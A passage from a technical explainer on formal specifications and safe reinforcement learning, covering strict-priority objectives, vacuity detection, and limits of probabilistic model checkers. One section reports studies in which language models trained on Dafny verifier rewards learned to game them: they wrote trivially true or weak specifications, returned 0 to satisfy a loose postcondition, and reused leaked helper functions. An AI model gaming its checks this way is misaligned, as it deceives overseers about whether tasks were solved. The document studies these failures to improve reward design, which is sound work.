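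The next stage is needed when success is not certain. Suppose that the corridor between C and D is locked, and that the robot knows two ways to fix the wire. A quick method damages it with probability 1/5 and a slow method with probability 1/10. For each state s, a linear program finds a number x(s), the highest probability of success from s. It fixes x at 1 in the states where success is certain, and elsewhere it requires x(s) ≥ 0 and, for every action a,

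x(s) ≥ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · x(s′)

The program minimizes the sum of all x(s) subject to these inequalities, so each x(s) equals the value of the best action in s. At the wire, the quick repair has value 0.8 and the slow one 0.9, so the state has value 0.9. The algorithm then deletes every action whose value is lower than that of its state, so it deletes the quick repair no matter how long the slow one takes.

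A second linear program finds the best discounted return v(s) in what is left. It minimises the sum of all v(s) subject to

v(s) ≥ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′))

for every remaining action, where r is the machine's reward. In our simplified office with the long way open, the result is 2.84 at a discount factor of 0.99.

### The best value may be out of reach

The second program's policy does not always satisfy the Büchi condition. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses a letter at each step. The letter *a* gives a reward of 1, the letter *b* gives no reward, and the condition is that *b* occurs infinitely often. The agent can always choose *b* later, so neither choice lowers the probability of success and the algorithm deletes neither. When the second program then maximizes reward, the resulting policy always chooses *a*, which violates the condition.

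With a discount factor of 0.99, choosing a forever returns 100. An agent that chooses b with probability 0.01 at every step satisfies the condition with probability 1 and returns 99. With a probability of 0.001 it returns 99.9. It can get as close to 100 as it likes, but every policy that satisfies the condition gives up some reward, so none of them is optimal. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, had already made the same point about a similar ranking. The algorithm therefore returns a near-optimal policy. The agent can follow the second program's recommendation and, with a small probability at each step, switch to a policy that satisfies the condition. Alternatively, it can switch after a fixed number of steps. (The patrol needs no such switch, because completing rounds is also what earns the reward.)

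This gap arises because the condition covers the whole infinite future while the reward is discounted. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) proved that if every objective in a strict order is discounted, there is an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. But with a discounted safety objective, late damage would count for almost nothing, just as late spills did for the cleaning robot.

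*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same strict order but maximises the long-run average reward instead of the discounted return. This avoids an odd feature of discounting, which gives a return of 99 to an agent that chooses a for 459 steps and then b forever, even though it earns nothing after the switch. The same agent's average reward is 0. The proof that the paper's learning method converges covers only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, or nearly so. That excludes an office in which a robot can break down for good.

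### Learning brings the weight back

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the linear programs cannot be used, so Hahn and colleagues turn the problem into one with a single total reward. In the first of two training phases, the robot collects the machine's rewards, and after each step the phase ends with probability 1 − γ, which replaces discounting. In the second, it collects nothing until the ζ construction from the previous section sends the run to the sink, where it receives a reward of f. If ζ is close enough to 1, the best total is approximately the discounted return plus f times the probability of success.

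So the learner maximises a weighted sum, and the ranking is strict only if f is large enough. The proof sets f using the largest difference in return between any two policies, divided by the gap between the highest probability of success and the next highest. A designer needs to know the transition probabilities to calculate this gap. In our simplified office, f has to exceed 3.8, the same number as the penalty for damage, for the same reason. If the chance of damage were 1/20, f would have to exceed 28.

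The experiments used standard Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state. They covered nine examples, with product models of 6 to 1,254 states and a discount factor of 0.99 for the rewards. The office patrol had 876 states and took 350,000 training episodes, or just under three minutes. Hahn and colleagues set f to 10 and started all the estimates at an optimistic value so that the robot would explore far enough to discover the long round. The robot learned to patrol and leave the wire alone.

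The values of the learned policies matched those from the linear programs, which is strong evidence that f was large enough in these nine models. This comparison does not help a designer choose f for an environment without a model. By our simplified arithmetic, a weight of 10 makes the repair worthwhile again once the chance of damage falls below about 11 percent.

### Would it have stopped the boat?

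Hahn and colleagues suggest CoastRunners as another use for their machines. The boat would collect discounted points, provided that it eventually finishes the race. They add that neither a reward machine nor formal logic can express this requirement directly.

We can test the suggestion with the amounts from the first section, 1 point for each step of circling and 50 for crossing the line, at a discount factor of 0.99. A boat that circles for n steps and then finishes immediately earns 100 − 50 × 0.99ⁿ. Going straight to the line earns 50, and circling for 460 steps first earns 99.5. There is no best n, because another step of circling always increases the total, just as there was no best policy for the agent choosing letters. A boat trained this way would circle the lagoon for as long as the solver's tolerance requires and then cross the line. It would finish, but the strict order does nothing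 to make it finish as soon as possible.

The boat circles because of the points for the targets, a shaping reward that, as DeepMind noted, was not potential-based. An ordinary reward machine could fix this by rewarding each target only once, or by rewarding only crossing the finish line, in which case discounting already favours an early finish. A strict priority order would help if the fastest route through the course risked sinking the boat. Shakerinava and colleagues describe tasks like this, where reaching the goal takes priority over saving time, as a common practical use of strict priorities.

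### What strict priority costs

Under a strict order, any gain in the probability of success outweighs any amount of reward. Even if the repair damaged the robot only once in a million attempts, the robot would always take the long way and complete a third fewer rounds.

Bozkurt and colleagues ranked three objectives in strict order: a safety rule, then a task written in LTL, then discounted reward. They tested the method on a grid where the robot can reach its work area by two routes. One route always gets there but breaks the safety rule with probability 0.2. The other never breaks the rule, but the robot gets stuck on the way with probability 0.36. If the designer combines the rule and the task into one formula, the robot takes the unsafe route, because it satisfies both with probability 0.8 there and only 0.64 on the safe route. When the safety rule is ranked first, the robot takes the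 safe route.

They present this as a reason to keep safety separate, and it's a good one if breaking the rule is much worse than getting stuck. But in theory, the method would accept the same 36 percent failure rate to avoid a violation probability of one in ten thousand. During training, however, the learner treats actions as equally safe when their estimated safety values differ by less than a tolerance, which Bozkurt and colleagues lowered from 0.5 to 0.05. It can therefore ignore risks smaller than the tolerance and choose between actions based on the lower-priority objectives.

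Strict priority gives up the continuity axiom of decision theory, which holds that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who drops this axiom but keeps the other standard ones can still rank gambles, using a list of numbers compared in order instead of a single number. Shakerinava and colleagues build on this theorem. Their example is an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They say such rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

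One usual alternative is to maximise a weighted sum, such as the return plus 10 times the probability of success. The other is to maximise the reward subject to a minimum probability of success, as in *RECREG* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning. The table shows the optimal policy under each in our simplified office at a discount factor of 0.99.

| Chance of damage | Reward only | Return + 10 × probability | Probability at least 0.9 | Probability first |
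|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | long way | long way | long way | long way |
| 1 in 5 | repair | long way | repair in half of all runs | long way |
| 1 in 20 | repair | repair | repair | long way |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | repair | repair | repair | long way |

With a weighted sum, the designer has to choose how much reward offsets a given amount of risk, and the right choice depends on the discount factor and the scale of the rewards. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which develops a learning method for strict priorities, notes that weighted sums require considerable domain knowledge and tuning.

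A minimum probability of success is easier to explain to someone who has to approve the robot, but it can lead to strange policies. With a 1-in-5 chance of damage and a minimum of 0.9, the best policy is for the robot to toss a coin at the start. On heads it always takes the long way, and on tails it attempts the repair. The robot earns 3.22 on average and succeeds with probability exactly 0.9, but in half of its runs it takes the full 1-in-5 risk. Like the cleaning robot, it must remember how its coin landed.

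Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, found that a coin toss can also be needed when both the objective and the constraint are about visiting places infinitely often, such as servicing a set of locations while returning to a charging station with at least a given probability. They proved that if any policy meets the constraint, a random choice at the start between two memoryless policies, which may themselves act at random, is always enough. There may be no such policy. If the long way were locked and the only repair failed one time in five, no policy could meet a minimum of 0.9, but the strict order would still return the policy that succeeds with probability 0.8.

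A small change to the model can defeat the strict order. Suppose every step in the corridors has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the robot. Any robot that keeps patrolling will eventually break, so the probability of patrolling forever is 0 under every policy. All policies tie on the first objective, so the algorithm deletes nothing. The reward alone then determines the robot's behavior, and the robot goes back to repairing the wire. Hahn and colleagues' remedy works in their office example because the model contains only one way for the robot to break down.

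A designer could replace "forever" with a finite target, such as completing 100 rounds. The long way then succeeds with probability 0.997 and an immediate repair with probability about 0.8, so under the strict order the robot again takes the long way, but only until it completes the hundredth round. After that, the condition is met whatever happens, and the best policy is to head for the wire.

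## Specifications met without doing the task

The patrolling robot's reward favoured a policy that broke the requirement to keep patrolling, which the designer could state. A policy can also satisfy everything the designer wrote and still not do the task.

Suppose an office robot brings coffee on request. When somebody presses a button, a light comes on (label *request*) and stays on until the robot brings a cup (label *delivered*). The designer writes "every request is eventually granted":

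G (request → F delivered)

The robot can satisfy this formula by bringing coffee or by unplugging the button before anyone presses it. If the button is unplugged, the light never comes on, so there is no request to grant and the formula is true.

When deliveries carry no risk, a model checker computes a maximum probability of 1 for satisfying the formula, and both policies achieve it. If every trip instead carries the same risk, however small, of permanently breaking the robot, and people keep pressing the button, a robot that serves them will eventually break, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. A robot that unplugs the button still satisfies it with probability 1. An exact conversion from formula to reward would not help, because unplugging is the better policy under the formula itself.

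### Replacing part of the formula and checking again

A formula is vacuously true when it holds only because the situation it describes never arises. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that about 20 percent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real mistake in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

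These mistakes are easy to miss because a model checker gives a counterexample when a property fails but usually no evidence when it holds. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) therefore recommends suspecting an error even after a successful check. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi) reports that Beer and colleagues had an efficient algorithm for detecting vacuity in a restricted set of properties, and that Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to more expressive languages and to every part of a formula.

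A model satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and would still hold if some part of it were replaced with anything else. To test a part that occurs only once, the program replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the harder formula still holds, that part made no difference. Testing the whole formula takes about one extra run for each part. *LASA* (2025), which presents a method for generating hardware security properties with a language model, repeats this bound from the earlier literature.

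In the coffee formula, replacing *delivered* with "false" leaves G ¬request ("there is never a request"), and replacing *request* with "true" leaves G F delivered ("the robot delivers infinitely often"). The table shows the results for three policies, assuming that trips never fail and that people keep pressing the button as long as it works.

| Policy | Original formula | G ¬request | G F delivered |
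|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugs the button at the start | true | true | false |
| Brings coffee for every request | true | false | true |
| Brings one cup, then unplugs the button | true | false | false |

The test correctly flags the first policy, because the formula holds whether or not the robot delivers anything. It also flags the second policy, which does what the designer wanted, because requests and deliveries both go on forever and the formula would hold even without the condition about requests. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman note that users find some vacuity results highly informative and dismiss others as meaningless, and propose a way to rank the results. Under the third policy, the robot stops working after one cup, but the policy passes the test because both parts of the formula affect the result.

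Each check in the table covers one policy. To cover all policies before training, a designer can compute the maximum probability of G ¬request in the MDP. Here it is 1, so some policy satisfies the original formula with certainty and never makes a delivery.

Replacing parts of a formula with constants is a less reliable test when the same part occurs more than once. For example, the formula G docked ∨ G ¬docked means "the robot is always docked or never docked". It holds in a model where the robot never leaves its dock, and it still holds if we replace both occurrences of *docked* with "true" or both with "false". But it would fail if we replaced them with a fact that changes over time, so *docked* does matter. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that the two constants are enough in propositional logic but not in temporal logic. A full test for repeated parts has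 to consider every way the replacement could vary, which makes the problem much harder for some temporal logics.

Some formulas are vacuous in every model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that these are the formulas that have a simpler equivalent, so a program can find them without a model of the environment. The racing-car property with two contradictory conditions is one of these formulas under one reading of its variables.

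### Making the assumption false

Designers often write specifications of the form "if the environment behaves, the system succeeds", because no system can succeed in every environment. For the coffee robot, this could be

G F request → G F delivered

or "if people keep asking for coffee, the robot keeps bringing it". The robot can satisfy this by making the assumption false. It can unplug the button at the start or after the first cup, and in either case people stop asking.

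Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) proposed a remedy in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*. Synthesis means computing a strategy automatically from a specification. Their environment has no probabilities and may do anything the rules allow, so the strategy has to work against every possible behaviour. They add a requirement, called non-conflictingness, that the environment must still be able to satisfy its assumptions after every history that can occur under the strategy.

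The coffee robot's office can be in three states: the light is off and the button works, the light is on, or the robot has unplugged the button. In the first state a person can still press the button, and in the second a request is already waiting. Once the robot has unplugged the button, nobody can make another request, so the assumption can no longer hold. The new requirement therefore forbids unplugging the button at any time, including after the first cup, a case the vacuity test missed. The robot must bring coffee whenever the light comes on, but it still satisfies the specification if people stop pressing the button for their own reasons.

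The usual algorithm for these specifications finds the states from which the system can either reach its next goal or stay where some assumption remains unmet. Majumdar and colleagues' version allows the second option only if the environment could still meet that assumption. It uses four nested fixed-point computations (which repeatedly enlarge or shrink sets of states until nothing changes) instead of three, but has the same asymptotic complexity.

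Requiring both parts, G F request ∧ G F delivered, works in an MDP in which people press a working button with a known positive probability, but not against an unrestricted environment. People might never press the button there, and no strategy could then meet the specification.

Non-conflictingness protects only the assumptions the designer has written. It also allows the robot to make requests rare, because people can still press the button infinitely often if the robot unplugs it for all but one hour a year.

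### Training with a program verifier as the reward

Recent experiments show how language models find weak specifications during training. The experiments use deductive program verification rather than model checking. The programs are in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each program has preconditions, which its inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which its outputs must satisfy. The verifier translates the program and its annotations into logical statements, which an automated solver tries to prove for all inputs. There is no MDP, and the verification does not cover all policies. The language model is the agent, and its reward depends on whether the proof succeeds.

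Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to write specifications for existing code. They first fine-tuned the models on examples, then rewarded them for specifications that had correct syntax and passed the verifier. The models learned to write weak specifications. In one task, a method searches an n × n grid for a princess. The reference specification required the returned position to contain the princess, but a model trained with the verification reward required only that both coordinates lie between −1 and n − 1. Other specifications contained postconditions such as 500 ≤ 5000, which are true of any program.

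Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specification strength. To receive it, a specification must accept at least the inputs that the reference accepts, and for those inputs its postcondition must imply the reference postcondition. The verifier can prove both conditions. The table shows the results on 512 test programs for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (14 billion).

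| Model and training | Passes the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B, verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B, strength reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B, examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B, verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B, strength reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The verification reward greatly increased the number of specifications that passed, but hardly any of the additional ones were as strong as the reference. For the small model, about 54 percent of passing specifications were as strong as the reference before reinforcement learning, and about 22 percent were afterwards. Adding the strength reward raised this share to about 46 percent. The corresponding shares for the large model were 54, 40 and 64 percent.

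The strength reward nearly eliminated trivial specifications, but many weak ones remained. Among 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward, Yan and colleagues found 4 trivial specifications, 60 that were too weak, and 51 that the verifier could not prove.

The strength reward also depends on the reference, which another language model had written. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a method that searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification required only that the item exist if the method returns "true", so a method that always returned "false" would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added that the method must return "true" if the first item matches. The new specification was provably stronger than the reference, so it earned the full reward, even though it did not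 cover matches later in the list.

Huang and colleagues replaced the comparison with negative tests. They run the program on an input, change the output to a wrong one, and check whether the specification rejects that input-output pair. In the list example, the reference specification rejected 2 of 8 pairs and the slightly stronger one rejected 5. Their own model's specification required "true" exactly when some item matches, and it rejected all 8.

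Huang and colleagues give a reward of 0.05 for a readable answer, 0.15 for code that compiles, 0.30 for passing the verifier, and up to 0.50 for the fraction of negative tests rejected. With these amounts alone, a vacuous specification would earn 0.50 without rejecting any negative tests, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. They therefore give zero reward to vacuous annotations such as the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false". A precondition of "false" excludes every input, so the verifier has nothing to prove.

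On longer programs that the 7-billion-parameter model had not trained on, its specifications rejected 24.3 percent of the negative tests, compared with 18.2 percent before reinforcement learning and 17.6 percent with the reference-based reward. The share that passed the verifier nearly doubled, to 10.4 percent. We can't tell how much the zero-reward rule contributed, because no experiment removed only that rule. Without the negative tests, a smaller model rejected fewer wrong outputs. Without the reward for verification, it rejected more, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning. An impossible postcondition rejects every output, right or wrong, so specifications need to be checked against the code as well as tested for strength.

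In these two studies, the model wrote the specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, instead trained a model to write code for specifications it was not allowed to change. The reward was 1 for code that passed the verifier and 0.1 for code that only compiled. A filter gave zero to answers that altered the specification or switched off verification. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

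Tan then inspected the model's answers to five of these tasks at successive points in training. One was a packing problem whose postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model returned 0, which met the specification but didn't solve the problem. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a helper function that computed it. The model called the helper, so it returned the right area and got the reward without working out a solution. Five tasks are enough to show that both problems occurred, but not how much of the 0.581 came from them.

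As a safeguard, Tan had a language model score tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the problem, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection. Tan deliberately allowed some leakage, so exploitable specifications may remain. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Removing exploitable tasks may explain part of the drop, but the filter also removed easy ones, and the new run drew on other sources and used a different answer format. In a further run, a larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times solved 31.1 percent of the held-out tasks. Tan warns that too many things changed to credit the feedback alone.

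In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards for language models. They concluded that the effect of an error depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger it than on how often it occurs. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. This suggests that letting a model write its own specification is riskier than giving it one, because it can write a weak specification for every task, whereas Tan's model could exploit only the weak ones it happened to receive.

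### Constraints that nobody wrote

Tan distinguishes the specification given to the verifier from the one the designer intended. A model checker, too, can check policies only against the specification it is given. If the designer of the coffee robot writes "never unplug the button" as a constraint, a search over all policies will find every policy that breaks it while satisfying the formula. If the designer omits the constraint, unplugging the button is just one way to satisfy the formula, and by the definition used so far it isn't a loophole, because it breaks no constraint.

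Adding the constraint closes only one loophole. The robot could still stand in front of the button so that nobody can reach it, or bring empty cups if *delivered* means only that a cup has arrived. The designer can forbid both after thinking of them, but until then a model checker will not report them as violations. Other formal tools have the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi point out that a proof checker for mathematics certifies the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, some of them vacuous statements. The auditors proved 398 of the findings mechanically.

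Mutating the specification, as in vacuity detection, can reveal that part of a formula has no effect, but it cannot supply a part that the designer forgot. The packing task's postcondition, "the result is at least 0", is much too weak, but it is not vacuous, because a program that returned −1 would fail it.

Negative tests can find this kind of weakness, but they compare a specification with the program's behaviour, which may itself be wrong. Yan and colleagues gave one of their models a faulty absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged. The model specified that the result must be at least 0, and the verifier rejected the code, which exposed the bug. Under the rewards used in training, this useful specification would have received a lower reward than one that described the faulty behaviour exactly. A test built from the faulty program would also treat −3 as the correct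 output for an input of −3.

A person can also review sample runs that satisfy the specification. In a small example of this, Tan read the answers to five tasks and found problems that were not visible in the average reward. For a finite model, the designer can choose samples more deliberately by asking a model checker for a run that satisfies the coffee formula with no requests, one with a single request, and one in which requests never stop. The checker can also look for the policy that satisfies the formula with the fewest robot movements, which would probably unplug the button. The designer would see at once that this is wrong, even without having anticipated it. But a reviewer sees only a few runs and only the facts that the model records, so a robot that brings empty cups will look normal if the model has no label for a full cup.

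Automated refinement seems a more direct answer. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which tightens specifications built from tasks of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one". In one example, an agent has to pass through a middle region to reach its goal, but part of that region is a trap with no way out. AutoSpec analyses the agent's trajectories and removes the trap from the region. It has four refinement procedures, which narrow the target or the safe region, add a waypoint, narrow the starting region, or add an alternative route. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original.

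AutoSpec was designed to make tasks easier to learn, and it refines a specification only when the learned policy satisfies it too rarely. Suppose the specification is "reach a state where the request light is off", and the robot learns to unplug the light. This satisfies the specification every time, so AutoSpec doesn't refine it.

Refining a specification can move it towards what the agent already does. One procedure shrinks the target region to the part around the states that the agent has reached. If the designer drew the region "at the desk" so large that it included the doorway, and the agent only reached the doorway, the refined target could be the doorway alone. Every trajectory that ended there would still satisfy the original specification, as the proof guarantees, but the agent would no longer have an incentive to go to the desk.

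## Too many states, and behaviour the model leaves out

Even a designer who has written down every constraint needs a model that a computer can search and that matches the agent's real environment. Most of the models so far were small. The cleaning robot's room had two states, and the largest environment in the Mungojerrie experiments had 122. Realistic environments have far more, and if the designer leaves out details to shrink the model, a proof does not cover those details.

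### Counting states

Suppose a robot moves on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 lamps that can each be on or off. A state records the robot's cell and every lamp's setting, so there are 100 × 2²⁰ states, or about 105 million. Each further lamp doubles the number. Attaching a reward machine with ten states raises the upper limit to about a billion, and a second robot multiplies that by up to 100. This growth is called state explosion. The product can be smaller than the limit, as in the coffee robot's corridor, where only four of the six pairs occurred.

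To estimate the memory needed, we assume that each robot has five actions, each action either succeeds or fails, and the program uses 16 bytes per transition. Adding a second robot also increases the number of transitions per state from 10 to 100, because there are 25 pairs of actions with four outcomes each.

| Model | States, at most | Memory for the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 20 lamps | 105 million | 17 GB |
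| With a ten-state reward machine | 1.05 billion | 168 GB |
| With a second robot as well | 105 billion | 168 TB |

Translating an LTL formula into an automaton can also add many states, and this step causes the doubly exponential worst case mentioned earlier. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from about ten years earlier. PRISM's methods at the time turned one fairness requirement into an automaton with 4 states, and a conjunction of two such requirements into one with over ten thousand. Translating a conjunction of three did not finish within a week. Newer translators avoid the step that caused this growth, and Andriushchenko and colleagues consider them ready for practical use. The robots' short formulas have small automata anyway, so for tasks like theirs the environment is the main obstacle.

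Solving the finished product takes only polynomial time, but that doesn't help much if its size doubles with every lamp.

### What current tools can handle

*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a test on 96 standard queries, each limited to 12 GB of memory and 30 minutes. Storm's default engine, which lists every state and transition, solved 73 of them. It ran out of memory on 16, ran out of time on 3, and returned a value off by more than 0.1 percent on 4. A mode that automatically picks an engine solved 84. With exact arithmetic, Storm returned no wrong values but solved only 43.

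In a 2019 competition, PRISM was about as fast as Storm when both used default settings on the 43 queries that all four general-purpose tools supported. Storm was clearly faster when settings were tuned for each query.

Loophole searches use queries with several objectives, and the answers to these can be wrong too. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran 46 such queries on PRISM, Storm and EPMC. On 12 of them, the tools disagreed about whether a suitable policy exists. The published comparison does not identify the right answers, because finding them was not trivial. A designer who relies on the answer "no such policy exists" should therefore repeat the query with a second tool or a stricter method.

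The number of states predicts running time poorly. The table shows results from the same comparison for stochastic games, which are MDPs where an opponent makes some of the choices. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and a ten-minute time limit. PRISM-games is an extension of PRISM, and Tempest is built on Storm.

| Game | States | PRISM-games, explicit | PRISM-games, decision diagrams | Tempest |
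|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManyMec | 75,002 | time-out | time-out | 98.6 s |
| avoid | 1,436,404 | time-out | 240.8 s | 12.9 s |
| investors | 14,569,251 | out of memory | 62.8 s | 171.2 s |
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | time-out | 110.8 s | time-out |

More recent figures are of the same order. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) presents a tool for checking properties that relate several probabilities. The tool handled one model with a million states in under ten minutes but timed out on another of nearly the same size. It spent almost all of its running time building the models. By these figures, a million states is often feasible on an ordinary computer, but more than ten million is feasible only if the model's structure suits the method. The grid with lamps has 105 million states even without a reward machine.

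### Checking one trained policy

Holding a trained policy fixed can make the model smaller. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this for neural network policies. It starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state until none are left, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the tool uses only the action the network chooses. The policy must not use memory, and there must be finitely many states and actions.

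| Environment | States, whole model | Transitions, whole model | States under the policy | Transitions under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 |
| James Bond (video game) | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |

The taxi policy visits only about 3 percent of the states. Storm calculated that the policy completes two jobs with probability 1 and never runs out of fuel.

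In the collision environment, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. On a laptop with 8 GB, Storm ran out of memory on the full model of a 10 by 10 grid. With the policy fixed, the tool built the chain in 52 minutes and Storm checked it in under 4. Fixing the policy barely reduced the number of states, because all million arrangements of the agent and obstacles on the 100 cells can still occur. The saving came from having fewer transitions, since the chain has one action per state instead of several. The check failed on a 12 by 12 grid, which has about 3 million arrangements and 89 million transitions.

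These policies were deterministic. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to policies that choose at random. Their program follows every action that has a positive probability and then averages the transitions:

p̂(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The table compares the result with two alternatives, a chain that follows only the most probable action in each state and the whole model without any policy. Each entry gives the number of states, the computed probability and the total time. For the whole model, the probability is the maximum over all policies.

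| Query | Most probable action only | Random policy | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 123 states, 0.7, 2.5 s | 496 states, 0.7, 11 s | 496 states, 1.0, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 8,192 states, 0.0, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 625 states, 0.84, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 0.84, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 1.0, 2.0 s |

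Fixing the random policy removed no states and reduced the number of transitions by only 29 to 42 percent. When the whole model fit in memory, checking it was much faster than checking the fixed policy, and it covered every policy. Nearly all of the time for the fixed policy went into building the chain, which requires running the network on every state. Gross and Spieker point out that the whole model has more transitions and so would run out of memory first in larger environments, as it did on the collision grid.

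In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while objects fall. The player is never hit if it always takes the trained policy's most probable action, but is hit with probability 1 if it samples actions from that policy. The less probable actions are presumably dangerous only occasionally, but over an unlimited climb one of them eventually causes a collision, just as the cleaning robot that spilled about once in 900 steps was certain to spill at some point. If a designer verified the simplified policy but deployed the random one, the proof would not apply to the deployed policy.

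None of these queries includes the reward. The whole-model result for Crazy Climber shows that some policy collides, but not whether such a policy earns a high return. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) states that in earlier work of this kind "the object under verification is the policy". If the designer trains the taxi again with the same reward and a different random seed, the old proof does not apply to the new policy, which may run out of fuel.

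Checking a single trained policy can still expose a loophole if that policy reaches the stated return and breaks the constraint. If it satisfies the constraint, another policy may still break the constraint and earn the same reward.

The policy under test may consist of more than a network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* applies the same method to language models. A program describes each state in a prompt, the model answers, and a parser turns the answer into an action, with a default action or an error if the answer is unreadable. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The result covers the prompt, model, parser and seeds together, so changing the prompt's wording produces a different policy that needs a new check.

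### Which answers are still proofs

If the full model is too large to check, a designer who wants to cover all policies can compress, simplify or sample it. The table shows how far each method can be trusted. A "real" loophole is one that exists in the full model, and a "yes" assumes accurate arithmetic.

| Method | Is "no loophole found" a proof? | Is a reported loophole real? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | yes | yes |
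| Merging equivalent states | yes, for properties that the merging preserves | yes, for the same properties |
| Abstraction that only adds behaviour | yes | not always |
| Partial exploration with bounds | yes, if the bounds exclude one | yes, if the bounds confirm one |
| Sampling | no | yes, apart from sampling error in the return |

A decision diagram stores a set of states, or a number for each state, as a graph that tests one variable at a time and stores identical parts only once. For example, a list of every setting of the 20 lamps in which an odd number are on would have 524,288 entries. A decision diagram needs 39 nodes, because after each lamp it only has to distinguish an odd count from an even one. The diagram loses no information, so both answers mean the same as they would for an explicit model.

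The compression depends on regularity. If every state has a different probability of success, a decision diagram has no repeated parts to share. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* reports that in the 2020 test, the engine based purely on decision diagrams supported 54 of the 96 queries and solved 40 of them. Several queries could be solved only with the help of decision diagrams. The same was true of safe_nav, the largest game in the table above, but on ManyMec decision diagrams were slower than both explicit tools.

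Another exact method merges states that behave identically. Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. In a Markov chain, merging them leaves the probability of every LTL formula unchanged. In *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026) note that realistic models often contain few equivalent states, and propose a reduction that depends on the formula.

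The paper's example is the coffee robot's formula, G (request → F delivered), with different labels. The formula's automaton ends in the same state after reading "request, delivered" as after reading "delivered" alone, so the program can replace two such transitions with one and multiply their probabilities. This reduces a chain of six states to four, even though no two of the six are equivalent. On standard benchmarks the method was up to 18 times faster than Storm alone. It applies to Markov chains, so a designer has to fix the policy first, and it preserves only the probability of the chosen formula. Because merging transitions changes the number of steps, a discounted return computed on the smaller chain could be wrong.

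### Abstraction and false alarms

Abstraction also merges states that behave differently. Suppose a robot works two steps from its dock, uses one unit of battery per step, and heads back as soon as the level falls to 5. It reaches the dock with 3 units left, so it satisfies the constraint that the battery never runs out outside the dock.

To save states, the designer merges battery levels 1 to 5 into "low". The battery can then go from "low" to empty in one step, because it does so from level 1. The model checker therefore reports that the robot may run out of power on the way back. This violation is spurious, since a battery that has just reached level 5 cannot be empty one step later.

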